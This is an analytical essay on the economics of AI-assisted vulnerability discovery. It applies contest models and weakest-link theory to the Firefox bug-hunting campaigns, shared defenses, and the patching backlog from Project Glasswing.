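Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* turns the race into a contest function, a formula for the outcome based on what both sides invest. Here investment means search effort, and one unit is enough to find one vulnerability. The defender includes everybody with an interest in repairing the software, so users, rival companies and outside researchers all add to its effort. If the attacker invests A and the defender D, and neither exceeds N, the expected number of vulnerabilities that only the attacker has is

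A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A vulnerabilities, and the fraction (N − D) / N of them are still unknown to the defender. In a program with 100 vulnerabilities, equal investment has these results:

| Vulnerabilities each side finds | Only the attacker knows | Finds an attacker needs to expect one unknown vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
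| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

At low levels of investment, the two sides rarely find the same vulnerabilities, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many that more searching by both leaves the attacker with less to use. For example, the attacker gains when both budgets double from 25 to 50, but has nothing left to use when they double again to 100.

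If success means one expected unknown vulnerability, the last column also gives the ratio A / D. The ratio is 2 / 50, or 0.04, when the defender has found 50 of the 100 vulnerabilities, and only 0.11 when it has found 90. It exceeds 1 when the defender has found 99. By this measure, parity protects a defender only when its search is almost complete, or in the trivial case where both sides have barely begun.

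The model assumes that the program gains no new vulnerabilities, that the number found rises in proportion to effort until none are left, and that each side's finds are independent of the other's. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the overall pattern survives when finds become progressively harder and when the two sides' finds overlap. But when finds become harder, the turning point comes at a very different level of spending. To find 99 of 100 equally difficult vulnerabilities, a random search that often finds the same flaw again needs more than four times the effort the model assumes. If costs double as Böhme and Falk measured, the last few vulnerabilities could cost more to find than all the others together.

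New code is a more basic problem, because a defender who has found every vulnerability in one version must search the new code in the next. Defenders can therefore reach the later, safer part of the curve only if they find vulnerabilities faster than programmers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that tools good enough for this would decisively favor defense.

Murphy and Stone point out that the pattern also requires the defender to spend the money. A company can be near the end of the curve for the browser it uses, which others search for vulnerabilities on its behalf, and at the beginning for its own billing system.

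### The Firefox campaigns

Firefox is the best public test of how far a well-funded defender can move along this curve. Pesoli and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in a two-week search of the browser in early 2026, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Mozilla then searched Firefox with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities from that search.

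The jump from 22 to 271 cannot be attributed to the better model alone. Between the two searches, Mozilla's engineers built a system that runs many agents in parallel, each assigned to a file, and requires them to confirm suspected flaws with a working test. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says this system had already found many serious flaws with Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits both the models and the system, and it has not published token budgets that would allow a comparison.

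The 271 vulnerabilities also differ in importance. Mozilla rated 180 as high in severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It rates certain kinds of crash as high without checking whether they can be exploited. An attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, because the browser isolates each website in a restricted process. If an attack requires two flaws that the defender hasn't found, and the defender has found 90% of all flaws, the chance that two flaws found by the attacker will both qualify is about 1%. If the defender has found only 10%, the chance is about 81%. Layers of protection therefore reduce the attacker's chance of success proportionally more when the defender's search is already thorough.

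In April, Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could now find them all. It argued that attackers had benefited because people could find flaws that machines couldn't. Fuzzers covered only part of the code, so an attacker who paid an expert to read the rest for months could find something that Mozilla's tools had missed. A model that finds everything an expert can would remove that advantage. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't, nor any flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found.

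The second part of this argument is more doubtful. Mozilla's engineers expect that future models won't discover wholly new kinds of flaws, because people designed Firefox in modules that they can understand. They acknowledge that this could change if AI writes so much code that people no longer understand it. But even familiar kinds of flaws can be too hard for one model to find and not for the next. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's flaws.

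Later figures support this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber identified 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reports a late-September count of 76 vulnerabilities, nearly half of them critical. A month later, Firefox 159 had 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). The article credits all 167 to OpenAI's tools, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figure of 81.

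These numbers are all far below April's total of 423 fixes, but they don't form a reliable trend. Firefox has released new versions more often since September, so each version covers less time. Mozilla also used to group many of its own finds into one security advisory and now publishes a separate advisory for each. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that counts of official vulnerability numbers are not a reliable measure of security. A real test of depletion would be to run the same model with the same budget on the same old code every few months.

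The evidence from other mature projects is mixed. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Google fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in Chrome in June. In curl, by contrast, Mythos Preview found almost nothing that earlier AI scanners had missed. Curl is far smaller than a browser, so a few searches may have found nearly everything such a model can find. It is unknown how many vulnerabilities remain that the model cannot find.

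AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each better model finds flaws that the previous one could not. It cites OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library in which continuous automated testing still finds problems after a decade. AISLE sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but GPT-6 Cyber's results in Firefox also support it.

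*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computation to examine whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense, like fractions, where another always lies between any two. It also draws on the halting problem, a proof that no single method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. The paper finds little reason to believe that the remaining supply is small. Its argument gives good reason to doubt any general promise to find every flaw, but it can't show that a particular program has many. A fixed version of Firefox has a finite amount of code, and developers can prove some small programs correct. A company needs to know how many vulnerabilities an attacker could afford to find, and that number can approach zero even if the total never does.

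### Similar models and the value of moving first

A few companies make most of the capable models, so an attacker and a defender may well use the same one. They would then find more of the same vulnerabilities, for two reasons. First, neither side would find the vulnerabilities that the model can't find, which might reduce N from 1,000 to 100. Second, the same remaining vulnerabilities would be easy for both sides, like the ten easy vulnerabilities in the middle row of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected in 2019 that highly optimized tools might overlap more in the vulnerabilities they find than people do, and in their model this would favor the defender.

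Nobody has published a good measurement of the overlap. The nearest figure comes from OpenAI's work on Firefox. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that, besides the 81 new vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Cyber helped show that 30 known ones were more serious than people had thought. Thirty is at best a minimum for the overlap, because the model may have found other known flaws whose ratings stayed the same, and it could not have found the hundreds that Mythos Preview had found and Mozilla had already fixed.

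Mozilla's breakdown of the 423 fixes in April helps a little. Outside researchers reported 41. Of the other 111 that were not part of the 271, about a third came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models, and a third from fuzzing and other methods. Roughly 115 of the 423, or 27%, came from sources other than Mythos Preview. The searches plainly differed in what they covered, but Mozilla credits each flaw to one source, so the breakdown doesn't show how often different sources found the same flaw.

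A defender could measure the overlap by giving two systems the same version of a program. Suppose each finds 100 vulnerabilities and 20 appear on both lists. The second system found a fifth of the first system's vulnerabilities, which suggests that it finds about a fifth of all of them and that the total is around 500. If 80 appear on both lists, the estimate is 125. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. If the two systems are similar, the estimate will be too low because both miss the same vulnerabilities. The defender should choose systems that differ as much as possible, and perhaps include a human expert.

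Overlap is worth most to the side that searches first. Suppose the defender has found a fraction f of the vulnerabilities before the attacker begins, and both then continue. The chance that the defender already knows the attacker's first find becomes

f + (1 − f) × k / (N + k)

If there are 100 vulnerabilities and both sides search at the same speed once the attacker starts, a defender who starts at the same time has a 1% chance of knowing about the attacker's first find, while one who has already found 90 has a 90% chance. A random search has to make about 230 finds, including repeats, to cover 90 of the 100, whereas the attacker needs only one to get its first vulnerability. But against a defender with that lead, the attacker needs about ten finds to get one that the defender doesn't know. The defender's finds help only if the repairs reach users in time.

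The same reasoning applies to an attacker who gets a new model first. Whoever starts searching on the day of release can use the model to pick up the easiest vulnerabilities to find, so a defender who waits a month is likely to find ones the attacker already has. According to 何, Ajit Varma, who heads Firefox, thinks AI is advancing fast enough for engineers to fix weaknesses before malicious users get to them. This is plausible for Firefox, since Mozilla had Mythos Preview months before any open-weight model came close to it.

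An attacker can also try to avoid the overlap. If most defenders use two or three well-known models, an attacker gains by using a model with different training, giving a common model unusual instructions, or adding a human expert who looks where models don't. The defender's chance in the earlier example would then fall from 82% toward 11%, even if neither side's budget changed. A defender can reduce this risk by dividing its budget among several different systems once the first one stops finding much. It would miss a few vulnerabilities that its best model would have found with more of the budget, but it would find some that an attacker using another model would otherwise have found first.

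## Combining many points of entry: weakest link, total effort and best shot

The race between attacker and defender to find a vulnerability concerns a single program. A company runs many programs on many machines, and an attacker may need to get past only one of them. How much a defender's compute protects the company therefore depends on how the security of each part contributes to the security of the whole.

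### Three rules for combining effort

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good, something people benefit from whether or not they pay for it, is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other cases. If each person is responsible for one link of a chain, the smallest contribution decides the result. If a single success is enough for everybody, only the largest contribution counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied all three rules to computer systems. When x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n defenders, security depends on:

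- total effort: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: the smallest of x₁ to xₙ
- best shot: the largest of x₁ to xₙ

A defender can decide which rule fits by asking what would happen if one team did nothing. The weakest-link rule fits if an attacker would get in however hard the other teams worked. The total-effort rule fits if security would fall only by that team's share of the work. The best-shot rule fits if security would stay the same as long as another team did the job well.

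A company network is usually a weakest-link case. Murphy and Stone describe how the credit reporting agency Equifax patched a critical flaw in March 2017, within days of a government warning, but missed one old web application. The patches on all the other servers didn't stop attackers from getting in through that application in May and taking records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut the application down on July 30.

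Pooled review of shared code is closer to total effort, since a flaw that any reviewer finds can lead to a fix for everyone. A discovery by a single expert is a best shot. For example, the WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers, and one researcher, Marcus Hutchins, greatly limited the damage for all the victims, though he had no connection to them.

The rule can change as a vulnerability moves from discovery to repair. Discovering Copy Fail was a best-shot problem, because one researcher's idea about where to look served every Linux user. Installing the patch was a weakest-link problem for any organization where one forgotten machine could expose the rest.

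### Who free-rides

In Varian's model, each defender adds effort until another dollar of it would reduce the defender's own expected loss by less than a dollar. Defenders with more to lose, or with cheaper ways to protect themselves, want more security.

Take two companies that depend on the same system. A break-in would cost company A $1 million and company B $100,000. Without any protection a break-in is certain, and every $23,000 of effort cuts the chance to a tenth of what it was. Alone, A would spend about $46,000, which leaves a 1% chance, and B would spend about $23,000, which leaves 10%. Together they spend:

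| Rule | Company A | Company B | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $46,000 | $0 | 1% |
| Weakest link | $23,000 | $23,000 | 10% |
| Best shot | $46,000 | $0 | 1% |

Under total effort and best shot, A's effort gives B more security than B would provide for itself, so B free-rides. Under the weakest-link rule, A gains nothing by making more effort than B, and B can't leave the work to A, so the company with less at stake sets the level for both. They could also get stuck at a lower level, even zero, because neither gains by raising its effort alone. Varian expects the highest of these levels, which both prefer, and shows that it is the only outcome if one company moves first and the other sees its choice.

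Hirshleifer found that groups fall slightly short of what would be best for them as a whole under the weakest-link rule, and severely short under best shot. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that people free-ride least under weakest link and most under best shot. Less free-riding doesn't make a weakest-link system safer, because everyone has to contribute to each improvement, so the best result the group can achieve with its resources is worse than under total effort.

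Adding more defenders with different costs improves security under total effort, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can do the work cheaply. It makes security worse under weakest link, because the group is also more likely to include somebody for whom the work is expensive. A company that grows by buying other companies could become less secure through the weakest-link effect, even if each purchase is about as secure as the last.

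The remedies differ too. For total effort, Varian recommends holding the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost liable for the others' losses. For a weakest-link system, he recommends a standard of care, with liability only for those who fall below it. A rule that every department must install patches within two weeks is one such standard.

### A contest over 50 systems

The simplest contest function for a single system is

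attacker's chance of success = A / (A + D)

where A and D are now the amounts the two sides actually spend on that system. Equal spending gives the attacker a 50% chance, and twice the defender's spending gives 67%. Only the ratio matters, so the units can be tokens or dollars as long as both sides use the same ones.

Suppose each side has 100 units and the defender has 50 systems. If the defender puts two units into each system and the attacker puts all 100 into one, the attacker gets in with probability 100 / 102, or about 98%. The two sides have equal totals, but the attacker uses 50 times as many units as the defender on that system. To bring the attacker's chance down to 50%, the defender would need 100 units on every system, or 5,000 in total.

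The defender is much more likely to prevent any break-in if every route into the 50 systems runs through one shared component, such as a login gateway. It can then spend all 100 units on that component and hold it half the time. But an attacker who takes the gateway may reach all 50 systems. If the systems are otherwise separate and equally valuable, the defender loses an average of 25 with the gateway, compared with about one when it spreads its budget. The gateway is therefore the better choice when a single break-in is already a disaster, but not when each break-in stays contained.

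The 98% figure depends on several conditions:

- The attacker can reach the system it chooses. If outsiders can reach only ten of the 50 and the defender puts ten units on each of those, the attacker's chance falls to 91%. If they can reach only one, it is 50%.
- Any of the systems will do, or the attacker knows which one holds what it wants.
- The defender can't move its budget to the system under attack in time.
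- The defender's work on one system does nothing for the others. If all 50 run the same program, one search and one patch can cover them all.

Knowing which system matters can be worth more than a large budget. Suppose only one of the 50 holds valuable data and the attacker doesn't know which. An attacker who puts everything into one randomly chosen system succeeds about 2% of the time. Putting two units into each system succeeds 50% of the time if the defender does the same. But a defender who knows where the data is can put all 100 units there and cut the attacker's chance from 50% to 2%. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make it much faster for attackers to identify vulnerable targets, which would erode the defender's advantage.

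When breaching any one system is enough, the formula implies that the attacker does better to spread its effort than to concentrate it. If each side puts two units into each of 50 systems, the attacker has a 50% chance of breaching each one, and the chance that all 50 hold is about one in a quadrillion. This result should not be taken at face value, because the formula gives even the smallest attack a fair chance against an equally small defense, while many real attacks need a minimum amount of compute. No model completed AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an attacker with 100 million tokens could try only three such networks, not 50.

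*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) compares this contest function with one where the higher spender always wins. Under that rule, if the defender spends two units on every system, an attacker could take one of the systems by spending slightly more than two. The attacker's best strategy is then to attack at most one system, chosen at random, and vary how much it spends, while the defender varies how much it spends on each system.

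In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the outcome depends only on the difference between their efforts. If the defender has more at stake relative to its costs, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker has more at stake relative to its costs, the defender has to make its maximum effort. An equal percentage fall in both sides' costs would not change which side has the advantage, so cheaper tokens would matter only if one side could use them better than the other.

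### A defender who must win everywhere

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modeled a conflict in which the defender must hold every front, the attacker needs to win only one, and both sides choose how many resources to commit. They found that having many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage, even if defense is easier than attack on each one. With enough fronts, the defender's expected gain from fighting is zero, and the defender sometimes gives up without committing any resources.

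The solution has a simple form when each front follows the A / (A + D) rule. Let m be the number of fronts, L the defender's loss if any front falls, and V the attacker's gain. The defender always fights if

L ≥ (m − 1) × V

Otherwise it fights with probability L / ((m − 1) × V) and spends nothing the rest of the time.

Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $1 million and gain the attacker $100,000. The company always defends itself if it has 11 fronts or fewer. At 11, it spends ten times as much as the attacker on each front but holds all of them only 35% of the time. At 51 fronts, it defends itself only one time in five, and its overall chance of holding every front is about 7%.

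Fronts in this model are separate ways in, each with an independent outcome. A company with 5,000 laptops that all run the same automatically updated software may have only a few fronts, while one with 60 applications written by different contractors may have 60. Standardizing on fewer products could therefore help more than a larger security budget, although a flaw in a standard product exposes every machine that runs it.

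Kovenock and colleagues tested the model on 96 students at Purdue University, with four targets and small cash payments. When the defender's prize was worth 2.5 times the attacker's, theory predicted that defenders would leave all four targets undefended 17% of the time, and they did so 12% of the time. Theory also predicted that attackers would attack all four targets, but they attacked at most one in more than half of the rounds. Attackers who spread out earned more when the researchers excluded cases of heavy overspending, but about the same when those cases were included. We can't predict what professional criminals will do from this experiment, but it suggests that people naturally concentrate on one target. An attacker with many AI agents could find it easier to attack every target at once.

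A defender that gives up on prevention can still limit its loss. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds the option of self-insurance, which reduces a defender's own loss when protection fails, as backups do for a company hit by ransomware. A defender with far too many fronts may gain more from reducing L than from spreading a little more compute over all of them.

### Waiting for the weakest link to show itself

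Defenders often don't know which link is weakest. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who faces 25 possible attacks and has only a rough idea of what each would cost to carry out. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack the defender hasn't blocked, as long as it is profitable. After each round, the defender can block the attack just used.

In their example, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost $15,000 and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. The table compares a defender who must choose all its defenses at the start with one who can add more later.

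| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses if there is one chance | Rounds with an attack | Initial defenses if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, the defender who can wait suffers more attacks but gets a 53% return on its security spending, compared with 31% for the one who can't, because it avoids paying for defenses against attacks that never come. With high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance doesn't know what to protect and protects nothing, while one who can respond later finds it worthwhile to start.

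British banks went through several rounds of this game. When they required a chip and PIN for purchases in shops, fraud there fell. But criminals used cloned cards to withdraw cash from foreign machines that lacked the new protection, and committed more fraud where no card was present. The banks had expected some of this, but not so quickly. Many banks then gave customers card readers for online payments.

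Waiting makes sense only if the defender can survive the first attack, notice it and block the route it used before the next one. A defender can't undo the theft of a database, and Equifax took more than two months to notice its intruder. Murphy and Stone expect attackers to use AI to prepare several exploits for the same target, so one patch would no longer stop them. In addition, Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own costs, not the harm to customers or the public.

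Cheaper attacks also give the defender more routes to block. With no uncertainty, 11 defenses are enough in the example because only 11 attacks cost $25,000 or less. If AI halved every attack's cost, the most expensive would cost $19,500 and all 25 would be profitable. A defender who had blocked the original 11 would still face 14 other profitable routes.

### Sharing signals across entry points

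A defender can also make many points of entry work in its favor. An intruder leaves signs, such as an unusual login, and a sign on one system can help the defender recognize the same intruder on another. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds a model around this. The chance of a break-in at one entry point is

q × h / (q × h + (1 − q) × (1 + δ × d × s))

where q is the chance before either side invests in AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, d is the defender's investment in AI, s is the amount of signal it can process, and δ is how effective each unit of its investment is. The attacker's investment raises h. It also lowers δ, because attackers learn to avoid whatever detects them or flood the defender with false alarms. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

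Suppose q is 20% and the defender's investment makes δ × d × s equal to 4. The chance of a break-in falls to 5%. If the attacker's investment then doubles h, the chance rises to 9%, and if it also halves δ, the chance rises to 14%. Halving δ helps the attacker only because the defender has invested, so more defensive spending can at first give the attacker more reason to invest. But with enough defense, attacking becomes less worthwhile.

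To compare the two sides, Bono divides the effect of one more unit of attacker investment by the effect of one more unit of defender investment. When this ratio, R, is below 1, the defender's unit does more. Suppose that the defender's capacity to process signals is fixed and it must divide that capacity among m entry points. Before either side has invested, the ratio is

R = R₁ × m / (1 + γ × (m − 1))

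where R₁ is the ratio for a single entry point and γ is the share of each signal's value that carries over to the other entry points.

If R₁ is 0.1 and the defender has 50 systems that share nothing, R is 5, so the attacker's unit does five times as much as the defender's. With full sharing, R is 0.1 however many systems there are. Sharing a tenth reduces R from 5 to 0.85. With partial sharing, R rises as the defender adds systems but levels off at R₁ / γ, which is 1 when a tenth is shared.

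Sharing cancels the effect of the number of entry points on this ratio, but not on the total risk. If each system has a 2% chance of a break-in and the outcomes are independent, a company with 50 systems has a 64% chance of at least one break-in. R also rises as the defender invests, so it may not stay low even if it starts low.

How much the defender needs sharing depends on whether its capacity is fixed. Bono is referring to the attention of human analysts, which doesn't grow when a company adds systems. A fixed token budget for AI monitoring is split among systems in the same way. If the company instead raises the budget in proportion to the number of systems, R stays at R₁ even without sharing, but its spending grows with every system.

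Bono derives the formula for R, and the effect of sharing on it, from the model's assumptions, which include identical entry points and free sharing. He also proves that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, as long as defenses don't erode too quickly. A company can't work out its own R₁ or γ from these results, and live trials of detection are a better guide to those values.

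Bono's claim about deterrence is less well supported. He argues that once sharing passes a threshold, attackers abandon complex attacks across many systems for simpler ones against a single system. But he assumes that the benefit of a complex attack falls steadily as sharing improves and eventually becomes negative, which nearly guarantees such a threshold. Even past the threshold, he expects a state that badly wants a particular target to change its methods and keep trying.

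Bono conjectures that, across whole industries, companies spend too much on their own defenses, which partly just divert attackers to other companies, and too little on sharing signals, since most of the benefit goes to others. The underspending on sharing follows from ordinary free-riding, but the overspending on defenses depends on attackers having to choose among targets. If AI agents let attackers go after every company worth attacking, one company's defenses would no longer divert them to another, and this reason for overspending would disappear.

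### Organizations with old systems and small budgets

A break-in at one small company doesn't usually open its competitors' systems, so the companies aren't links in a chain. Researchers sometimes call this a weakest-target game, in which attackers harm only the least protected. A company can be safe by being a little harder to attack than its neighbors. Murphy and Stone argue that the scarcity of skilled attackers has protected many companies in a similar way. The UK government survey they cite found that only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had trained staff in cybersecurity in the past year.

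Being harder to attack than its neighbors protects an organization less when attackers have the resources to pursue them all. Each organization then has to be secure enough that attacking it isn't worthwhile, whatever the others do. Inside the organization, the weakest-link rule still applies, and old systems are often the weakest links because nobody can patch them or remembers they exist. Years before the Equifax break-in, an audit found eight problems with the company's patching and recommended an accurate inventory of its systems. Equifax didn't carry out the recommendations in time, and it later paid at least $380 million to compensate users.

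For such an organization, buying more AI searches of well-kept systems does little. Suppose it has 100 units to spend on 50 systems and faces an attacker with 10. If it spreads its budget evenly, an attacker who concentrates on one system succeeds 83% of the time. If all access runs through one gateway that gets the whole budget, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time. The improvement comes from closing the other 49 routes, and it disappears if one forgotten server still connects directly to the internet. A small budget should therefore go first to listing every system, then to shutting down or disconnecting the old ones, and finally to searching what remains.

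Murphy and Stone observe that companies like these tend to increase security spending sharply after a successful attack. This resembles Böhme and Moore's patient strategy, but the evidence doesn't favor it. A 2014 health care study cited by Murphy and Stone found that voluntary investment before an attack was the strongest indicator of good security.

### Pooled spending on open-source software

The case for pooling compute is clearest for open-source libraries, because one search can protect every company that uses the code. For example, Google used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database engine, and it was fixed before the affected version was released. Other SQLite users benefited without paying for the search. Varian's total-effort model predicts this pattern, in which the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work.

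It also predicts that the work will fall short. Suppose a library has one large user that would lose $1 million in a break-in and 99 small users that would lose $100,000 each. As in the earlier example, every $23,000 spent on searching cuts the chance of a break-in by 90%.

| Users of the library | Spending without an agreement | Expected losses | Best spending for the group | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
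| One large and 99 small | $46,000 | $109,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 small | $23,000 | $1 million | $69,000 | $10,000 |

If a library has a large user, an agreement to pay another $24,000 would save the group about $99,000. If it has only small users, paying another $46,000 would save them about $990,000, but nobody would obviously organize the payment. Common funds therefore do the most good for libraries that many small organizations use and no large one depends on. The last improvements could cost much more than in this example, since Böhme and Falk found that each additional discovery costs more than the last.

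The order in which users commit their money can also matter. Varian shows that a user who commits first can sometimes choose to spend little or nothing and leave the spending to others. Security is highest when the users with the least to gain relative to their costs commit first, because the user with the most to gain then can't leave the spending to them.

If a hundred companies pool their money but all run the same model, the extra runs help only until that model stops finding new flaws. After that, further discoveries depend on a better model, a different method or an expert with a new idea, so the problem changes from total effort to best shot. A fund for a neglected library should therefore begin with many runs of an affordable model. If others have already searched the library thoroughly, the fund should pay for the best or most unusual search it can get.

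## Counting the work of repair

Finding a vulnerability protects users only once someone fixes it. A pooled search of an open-source library can produce hundreds of reports in a week, and people then have to check each one and write, review and release a repair. Whether more search compute makes the library safer depends on how much of that work its maintainers can do.

### Five costs of a repair

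Pesoli and colleagues split the cost of a repair campaign into five parts:

total cost = finding candidates + validation + proving impact + preparing patches + review and release

Candidates are possible flaws flagged by the model, and the cost of finding them is mostly tokens. Validation means trying to reproduce each candidate and discarding false alarms and duplicates. Proving impact means working out whether an attacker could really use the flaw, which determines how urgent the repair is. Preparing a patch includes writing tests for it, and maintainers then review and release the change. The cost of each step from validation onward is roughly the number of items times the hours per item times an hourly wage. Only candidates that turn out to be real flaws need the steps after validation.

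In the two-week Firefox search with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and 22 of them described vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not disclose the cost of the search, so Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000. They put validation at half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, for a total of $5,600 to $56,000. The table takes values from those ranges and adds assumed hours for the other three tasks, with all labor at $150 an hour.

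| Task | Hours | Cost | Cost if candidates are ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | – | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Validating 112 reports | 112 | $16,800 | $16,800 |
| Proving the impact of 22 flaws | 88 | $13,200 | $13,200 |
| Preparing 22 patches | 176 | $26,400 | $26,400 |
| Reviewing and releasing them | 132 | $19,800 | $19,800 |
| Total | 508 | $86,200 | $77,200 |

Making the search ten times cheaper would reduce the total cost of a repair by only 10%, from about $3,900 to $3,500. Halving the human hours would reduce it by 44%. More accurate reports would also save more than cheaper ones. If 94% of the reports had been real, Anthropic would have needed to send only about 23 to get 22 vulnerabilities, and validation would have cost $13,300 less.

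A defender could instead keep spending $10,000 on the search and get ten times as many candidates. Each repair would still cost about $3,500, but the human work would grow to 5,080 hours, or about two and a half years for one person. If the maintainers don't have that time, they won't get to most of the extra candidates.

The time maintainers spend also depends on how much of the work the finder does. In this example, maintainers spend 23 hours on each repair if they receive raw candidates, but six if the finder validates the flaw, proves its impact and supplies a tested patch. Pesoli and colleagues therefore propose measuring such campaigns by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. They argue that companies that depend on open-source software should pay for the earlier steps, because many maintainers work unpaid on nights and weekends.

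### What happened to Glasswing's findings

The best public record of this work covers the open-source part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
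| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages don't form a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic says that human review is the step that limits the rate, and that many confirmed bugs are still waiting to be reported for lack of capacity.

On May 22, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 had been patched. Over the next 164 days, about 21 flaws were reported and three patched per day. The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled to nearly 4,500.

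Many of those reports are recent, and patches take time. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only about 40% of those flaws after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals.

The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's total of candidates rose by nearly 12,000, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. The figure of 15 is misleading, because Anthropic's dashboard shows a much larger increase. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September, so by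 the dashboard's count maintainers released about 200 more in the following two months.

VulnCheck also misreads the rise in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. Garrity has better evidence of the downside of waiting, since 18 of the published flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them.

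The criticism of report quality is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service for open-source projects that leaves validation to maintainers. The curl project judged that 19 of its 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. About a quarter of the assessed reports were vulnerabilities, compared with the 94% of findings that outside firms confirmed. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the firms also count known flaws and bugs that maintainers won't fix, and because curl has already been searched unusually thoroughly. The maintainers' verdicts are still more useful for planning their hours.

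These counts leave out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The program had about 50 partners in May (The Hacker News, 2026). These companies have paid engineers and control their own releases, so their repair rate could be much higher than volunteers'.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they need more time to design patches. In August the company offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. According to TNW (2026), the credits will fund patching of widely used projects, automated scanning and patching, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Credits buy AI use, so they help with finding flaws and drafting patches but don't pay volunteers for the hours they spend on review.

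### Time to install against time to exploit

Users also have more patches to install. In May, the NCSC told organizations in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) to expect a wave of patches for decades of accumulated weaknesses. By November 9, CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, had gained 93,450 entries that year, or about 300 a day, according to VulnCheck. No organization runs all the affected software, and attackers use few of the flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite a VulnCheck finding that only about 1% of the 2025 entries had confirmed attacks by the end of that year. At that rate, about three of each day's 300 entries would need urgent attention, but it's hard to identify them in advance.

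For some flaws, even immediate patching is too late. Pesoli and colleagues also report that VulnCheck counted 884 vulnerabilities that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025. Attacks on 29% of them began on or before the day the catalog entry appeared. Installing patches faster can help with most of the other 71%.

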